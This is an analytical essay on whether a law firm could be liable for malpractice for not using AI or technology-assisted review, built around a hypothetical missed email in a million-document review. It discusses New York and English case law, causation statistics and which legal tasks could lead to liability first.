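No client seems to have sued a lawyer for avoiding AI, so the best way to test Furman's prediction is to apply New York law as of December 2026 to a hypothetical lawsuit.

Suppose a manufacturer sues its distributor for $5 million. The distributor hands over a million documents, and the manufacturer's law firm pays people to read them all, without generative AI or even technology-assisted review (TAR). At a minute per document, this takes nearly 17,000 hours. In one email, a manager at the distributor admits breaking the contract. A reviewer marks the email irrelevant, nobody at the firm looks at it again, and the manufacturer loses at trial. A new lawyer later finds the email, and the manufacturer sues the firm for malpractice.

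The firm could hardly deny that the manufacturer was its client, and the $5 million is a definite loss if the email would have won the case. The two sides would argue about whether the firm was careless and whether using AI would have changed the outcome.

### What an expert could say

In *Kliger-Weiss Infosystems, Inc. v Ruskin Moscou Faltischek, P.C.* (2025), the Appellate Division, Second Department, compared a lawyer accused of malpractice with a "competent and qualified" attorney, rather than the average or most highly skilled one. The manufacturer therefore doesn't have to show that most lawyers use AI, and the firm doesn't have to match the best-equipped firms in the city.

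The manufacturer would normally need an expert to describe what competent lawyers do. That expert could fairly say that litigators have used TAR for more than a decade, and that a competent one would at least consider it for a million documents, but would find it harder to say that a competent litigator would always use it. There is even less evidence about generative AI, because surveys don't show how many litigators use it for this kind of search. The manufacturer should therefore base its claim mainly on the failure to use TAR, and the first successful claim of the kind Furman predicted may also concern TAR rather than generative AI.

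Experts on both sides would also look for support in the guidelines that the New York State Bar Association approved in October, which separately cover client authority, verifying AI-assisted work, and communication and consent. They would matter little if the firm had finished its review before the guidelines existed.

A client doesn't always need an expert. In *Kliger-Weiss*, a technology company settling a lawsuit wanted to keep an "evergreen" clause from an earlier contract (such clauses usually renew an agreement automatically). It alleged that its lawyer had promised to include the clause, left it out, and told the company to sign anyway. The judges said the company didn't need an expert to prove carelessness on those facts. The manufacturer could argue the same if it had told the firm to use AI and the firm had agreed but not done so. For now, a client who wants a lawyer to use AI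 can strengthen its position considerably by putting the request in writing and getting the lawyer to accept it.

### The freedom to choose a method

The firm would argue that reading the documents was one of several reasonable ways to do the job. Its main authority would be *Rosner v. Paley* (1985). Rosner had sued the lawyers who advised her to settle a dispute over a family trust. Those lawyers tried to pass some of the blame to her new lawyers, who had told her to ask a court about her position as a trustee, and listed other things the new lawyers could have done. The New York Court of Appeals threw out the claim against the new lawyers without a trial. Rosner faced a real possibility of personal liability, so asking the court was reasonable even if there were alternatives.

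The manufacturer's claim would be harder to dismiss so early. A judge can tell from the papers that a worried trustee is sensible to ask a court for instructions, but will probably need experts to say whether it still makes sense for people to read a million documents.

The firm could use *Rosner* to defend its choice of method, but not the reviewer's decision to mark the email irrelevant. *Burns v Sobieraj* (2026) is a very similar medical case. A doctor read X-rays of a patient's lungs and failed to identify an abnormality as possible cancer. The trial judge told the jury that doctors are not liable for mere errors of judgment, and the jury cleared him. The Appellate Division, Fourth Department, ordered a new trial because there was no evidence that the doctor had chosen between acceptable alternatives.

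If the reviewer missed an obvious admission through carelessness, the manufacturer can win without mentioning AI. But even a careful team reviewing a million documents will miss some relevant ones, so one missed email doesn't prove carelessness. The manufacturer needs the argument about AI only if the reviewers did their job reasonably well and the method itself was the problem.

The firm would then have to defend the method, with much the same reasons it could give in a fee dispute:

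- **Cost** is a poor defense here, because 17,000 hours of reading is expensive. It would be a good one for 500 documents, since setting up and testing the software could take longer than reading them.
- **Confidentiality** is a good answer if the firm asked the distributor for permission to load the documents into a secure system and the distributor refused, but not if the firm never asked.
- **Client instructions** can end the claim if the manufacturer knew what manual review might miss. An old ban aimed at chatbots is less helpful to the firm, which could have asked whether the manufacturer meant to rule out TAR too.

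### Rejecting AI and never considering it

A firm that considered AI and decided against it is in a better position than one that never thought about it, although both may have missed the same email. The clearest New York authority for this is also medical. A surgeon removing a very large tumor had accidentally tied off the artery to the patient's only kidney. As Ciparick (2002) explained in *Nestorowich v. Ricotta*, a judge should give the instruction about errors of judgment only when a doctor has considered and chosen among acceptable treatments. Otherwise it could become "a cloak for professional misfeasance". (The surgeon still won, because the court thought the mistaken instruction had done no harm.)

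The manufacturer would have to persuade a court to apply this to lawyers. It's a reasonable step, because the Court of Appeals drew on the same 1898 medical decision in both *Rosner* and *Nestorowich*. But the judges in *Rosner* looked only at whether the advice was reasonable, not at how the new lawyers had arrived at it. The firm could argue that its own thought process is equally irrelevant.

Even if the manufacturer won that point, it would still have to prove carelessness. A firm that never considered AI loses the protection for deliberate choices, but it still wins if competent lawyers would have had people read the documents anyway. A firm that did consider AI needs a sensible reason for rejecting it, not just a partner's general dislike of computers.

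A record of why it decided not to use AI would help a firm defend itself. In *Bassim v. Halliday*, a client complained that his lawyers had used only 30 of 168 alleged inconsistencies in the case against him. The judges found no malpractice, noting that the lawyers had discussed the strategy with him and explained their reasons. A firm could similarly test a tool on a few thousand documents, record that it handled scanned handwriting badly, and tell the client why people would do the work instead.

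### How an English court would differ

An English court would start from *Bolam*, under which professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a "responsible body" of their peers accepts as proper. In that case, a hospital gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant, and he suffered serious hip fractures. Doctors disagreed about the drug, which made fractures less likely but carried a small risk of death. The jury found for the hospital. Lawyers can disagree about AI in much the same way, because it prevents some mistakes and causes others.

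Judges rarely use the *Bolitho* exception for illogical opinions, and the claimant in *Bolitho* lost because the defense experts' view was defensible. In the manufacturer's case, "we have always read everything" would be a weak reason for not using AI, given research on how much human reviewers miss, and "most of the documents were handwritten" would be a much better one. The nearest American counterpart to *Bolitho* is Hand's passage about callings that lag behind, which courts seldom apply to professionals.

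Two lawyers at Hogan Lovells, writing for Legal Futures, accept that confidentiality, cost and client instructions can all be good reasons not to use AI for now, but say lawyers need to think those reasons through at the time rather than put them together later "as a generic objection to AI". This is close to the distinction in *Nestorowich*. They also point to *Gormsen v Meta* (2025), in which the Competition Appeal Tribunal let the solicitor in charge choose how to review documents, but declined to treat AI-assisted review as necessarily experimental when people check its quality. Both a firm defending manual review and its former client could therefore cite the ruling.

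The manufacturer would probably do better on this part of its claim in England than in New York. Given the disclosure rules in the large English commercial courts, it would be hard to find a responsible group of solicitors who would not at least raise TAR for a review of a million documents.

### Would AI have found the email?

Brian Lamoureux, the Rhode Island lawyer, expects clients to struggle with causation. He told New England Biz Law Update that a client would face "an uphill battle" to show that using a particular tool in a particular way, at a particular time and with a particular prompt, would have changed the outcome. He said AI tools are so "black boxed" that even the companies behind them have trouble explaining how they work.

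He is right about many kinds of legal work, but document review is an exception. The manufacturer only has to show that the software would have picked out the email, not explain why. If the million documents still exist, an expert can test this by running the software of the time on them, much as in a fee dispute. People who don't know about the email would have to write the prompts, because anyone who knew about it could easily write one that found it. Several people should write them, since results vary with the wording. If the email turned up in nine runs out of ten, the firm's objection would be weak.

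The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached a similar view about AI in general, concluding that the difficulties of proving causation with opaque systems are "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). The final version of its statement also discusses "material contribution", a principle that sometimes lets a claimant succeed when several parties each contributed to a single harm but no contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. That principle would not help the manufacturer, which is suing one firm over one missed document.

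A test may be impossible if the old version of the tool no longer exists. The manufacturer could then try to rely on average performance. Suppose that in collections like this one, people find 60 of every 100 relevant documents and AI finds 85. In the worst case for the manufacturer, all 15 documents that AI misses are among the 40 that people miss. AI would still find the other 25, which is 62.5% of the 40. On these figures, AI would more likely than not have found the email.

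The same reasoning is not enough with a weaker tool. If AI finds 75 of the 100, the 25 it misses could all be among the 40, so it would be certain to find only 15 of the 40, or 37.5%.

| Relevant documents AI finds, out of 100 | Least it could find of the 40 that people missed | Guaranteed share | Share if the two sets of mistakes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 15 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 80 | 20 | 50% | 80% |
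| 85 | 25 | 62.5% | 85% |
| 95 | 35 | 87.5% | 95% |

If people find a share *m* of the relevant documents and AI finds a larger share *a*, the guaranteed share is (*a* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*). It exceeds one half only if AI misses fewer than half as many relevant documents as people do. Grossman and Cormack's averages (77% for TAR and 59% for manual review) would not meet this demanding test, because they give a guaranteed share of only 44%.

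A client with a figure like that hasn't necessarily lost, because the guaranteed share is a minimum, not the best estimate. As the last column shows, the 75% tool would find 75% of the documents people missed if its mistakes were unrelated to theirs. The actual figure depends on why people missed the email. If it was a bad scan or used a code word, the software might well have missed it too. If it was a plain admission that a tired reviewer overlooked, the software would probably have found it. The manufacturer's email was plain, which helps the client's case.

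The calculation also depends on some assumptions:

- Both percentages describe the same sort of collection and the same definition of relevance.
- The email was no harder for AI to find than the other documents that people missed.
- AI reached 85% without flagging so many irrelevant documents that nobody could have read them. A tool that marked everything relevant would find 100% and be useless.
- A lawyer who saw the email in the AI's results would have understood its importance.

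The percentages are estimates. If an expert measured the 85% on a sample of only 100 relevant documents, chance could move it by about seven points either way, and at 80% or below the guarantee would no longer exceed one half. The manufacturer only has to prove that its account is more likely than not, so it can still rely on the best estimate. But New York judges reject "mere speculation" about what would have happened, and a judge might consider an average from other people's documents to be just that. A test on the actual documents would be much more convincing.

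New York procedure gives the manufacturer some help before trial. To get a malpractice claim dismissed on summary judgment, a law firm must show that at least one element is missing, and can't just point to gaps in the client's evidence. The firm in *Kliger-Weiss* failed to do this for causation. If nobody can tell what an AI tool would have found, as Lamoureux suggests, the manufacturer's former firm can't easily prove that the tool would have missed the email. That uncertainty could allow the claim to reach trial, but there it would help the firm, because the manufacturer has to prove causation.

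The manufacturer must also show that the email would have won the original case. Suppose AI had a 62.5% chance of finding the email, and the manufacturer had a 70% chance of winning with it. The chance that AI would have led to a win is 0.625 × 0.70, or about 44%, which is less than half. If a good test raises the first figure to 95%, the combined chance is about 67%. Judges don't usually ask jurors to multiply probabilities, but a defense lawyer can remind them that two separate things had to go right.

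### A missed argument and a slow draft

The claim would be much harder to prove if the firm had missed a legal argument instead of an email. An expert would prove very little by giving the old case to a current model and getting the argument back. The model may be far better than anything available at the time, and it may have been trained on later court decisions or articles that discuss the argument, perhaps including some about the manufacturer's own case. Lamoureux's point about prompts also matters more here, because legal research is open-ended and a small change in the question can produce a different answer.

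A client couldn't rely on statistics either. No lawyers took Vals AI's August test of legal research, so nobody can use it to work out how many points AI would find that lawyers miss.

Courts also give lawyers wide freedom to choose arguments. The Commercial Division Blog (2017) quotes a New York appellate ruling in favor of the law firm Alston & Bird, whose former client objected to its choice of evidence. The judges said that choices of legal theory and evidence are commonly strategic, and that a lawyer isn't liable for an honest mistake "where the proper course is open to reasonable doubt". In *Dimond v Salvan*, a client listed many points that she said her lawyer should have raised in an earlier malpractice case. The court found that none of them addressed her expert's lack of qualifications, which was why she had originally lost.

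A lawyer who overlooked an argument that ordinary research would have turned up may be liable regardless of AI, as Jerome Lewis was in California for failing to research his client's pension rights. Missing an argument that only an exceptional lawyer would have thought of was probably not careless. AI matters only for arguments between these extremes, which competent lawyers would have found with AI but not without it. The number of such arguments may be growing, but a client would have difficulty proving that a particular argument was one of them.

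If the firm's only fault was to spend 40 hours on a brief that AI could have helped it finish in 15, the manufacturer would do better to challenge the bill than to sue for malpractice. A malpractice claim would make more sense if the delay caused other harm, such as a missed deadline. Lawyers were already liable for missed deadlines before AI, so the manufacturer would not need to mention it.

### Which tasks could lead to liability first

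Claims about some tasks could succeed much sooner than claims about others. The order below depends mostly on how settled lawyers' practice is and whether an expert can redo the work with AI to see what it would have done.

1. **Searching a large collection of documents.** A claim could succeed now on unusually good facts: a huge collection, a plain document, no reason for avoiding software, and a successful rerun. Early in 2026, before the English taskforce had finished its statement, Caroline Hearn said in Pinsent Masons' *Use of AI in litigation could itself become contentious, says expert* that expectations could develop until failing to use AI for document review led to claims against professionals.
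2. **Finding particular clauses in contracts.** When a client is buying a company, its lawyers may have to check hundreds of contracts for terms that let a customer cancel after the sale. An expert can repeat this work too, and the cost of a missed clause can be easy to calculate. But there is no equivalent of the long history of TAR, and the best AI agents of late 2026 still leave out important points in most complicated deal tasks. Any early duty would probably be to use AI as a second check on people's work, not to replace them.
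3. **Legal research.** Lawyers already have a duty to do it properly, and the main research platforms now include AI. That could make its use ordinary practice fairly quickly, but causation would remain difficult for the reasons above.
4. **Drafting.** Competent lawyers write in very different ways, and a better-written brief rarely changes the result. In the April 2026 trial with law students, AI sometimes made strong drafts worse.
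5. **Negotiating, questioning witnesses and advising on strategy.** These tasks depend on a lawyer's judgment, and nobody can rerun a negotiation. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports on a proposed advisory opinion under which AI agents should never take depositions or negotiate claims. A lawyer can hardly have a duty to hand over work that a bar association wants to keep away from AI, although the proposal is about agents and would not necessarily stop a lawyer from using AI to prepare.

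Legal research might overtake contract review if a court ruled in an early case that a competent lawyer would have run an AI search. One such ruling could have more influence than several years of surveys. But judges can rule only on the cases that clients bring, and a client's lawyer will prefer one in which causation is easy to prove.

### Would liability make lawyers careless?

One objection to this kind of liability is that fear of being sued would make lawyers rely too heavily on AI. They might run every case through a chatbot, mainly to be able to say so later, and not check the results properly. The harm could be hard to see. Cécile Perrault, a tax disputes lawyer writing in the Law Gazette, worries less about invented cases than about a clause that looks sound but weakens the client's position, or a summary that leaves out an important qualification. She adds that AI can quickly repeat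 the same error across many clients' cases.

The usual reply is that the standard of care also applies to unchecked use of AI. The manufacturer could sue just as readily if the firm had used AI, ignored signs that the AI was missing documents, and lost the email as a result. Perrault discusses *Cork v Smith* (2026), in which AI-assisted material reached the High Court in London without adequate checking. The law firm apologized and reported itself to its regulator. In New York, Part 161 requires lawyers to review AI-assisted court papers carefully, and judges can impose sanctions even if the client has lost nothing.

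That is a good answer on the law, but it is less reassuring about what lawyers will do, because they respond to the risks they notice. Clients may never discover a subtle error in a contract or a letter of advice, and they seldom discover documents that their lawyers missed, either. The manufacturer found its email only because a new lawyer happened to look. Both kinds of carelessness mostly go unpunished, so it isn't clear that liability for avoiding AI would push lawyers strongly in one direction.

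The objection is also stronger for some tasks than for others. A duty to use software for document review needn't lead to blind trust, because lawyers can check the results by sampling. But checking a draft contract for a subtle weakness can take as long as writing it, so a duty to use AI there would tempt busy lawyers to skip the check. Courts could avoid most of the danger by finding lawyers careless only when they refused a tool whose work they could have checked at a reasonable cost. Small firms would still have a legitimate complaint, because they would have to pay for both the tool and the checking and have fewer cases to spread the expense over.
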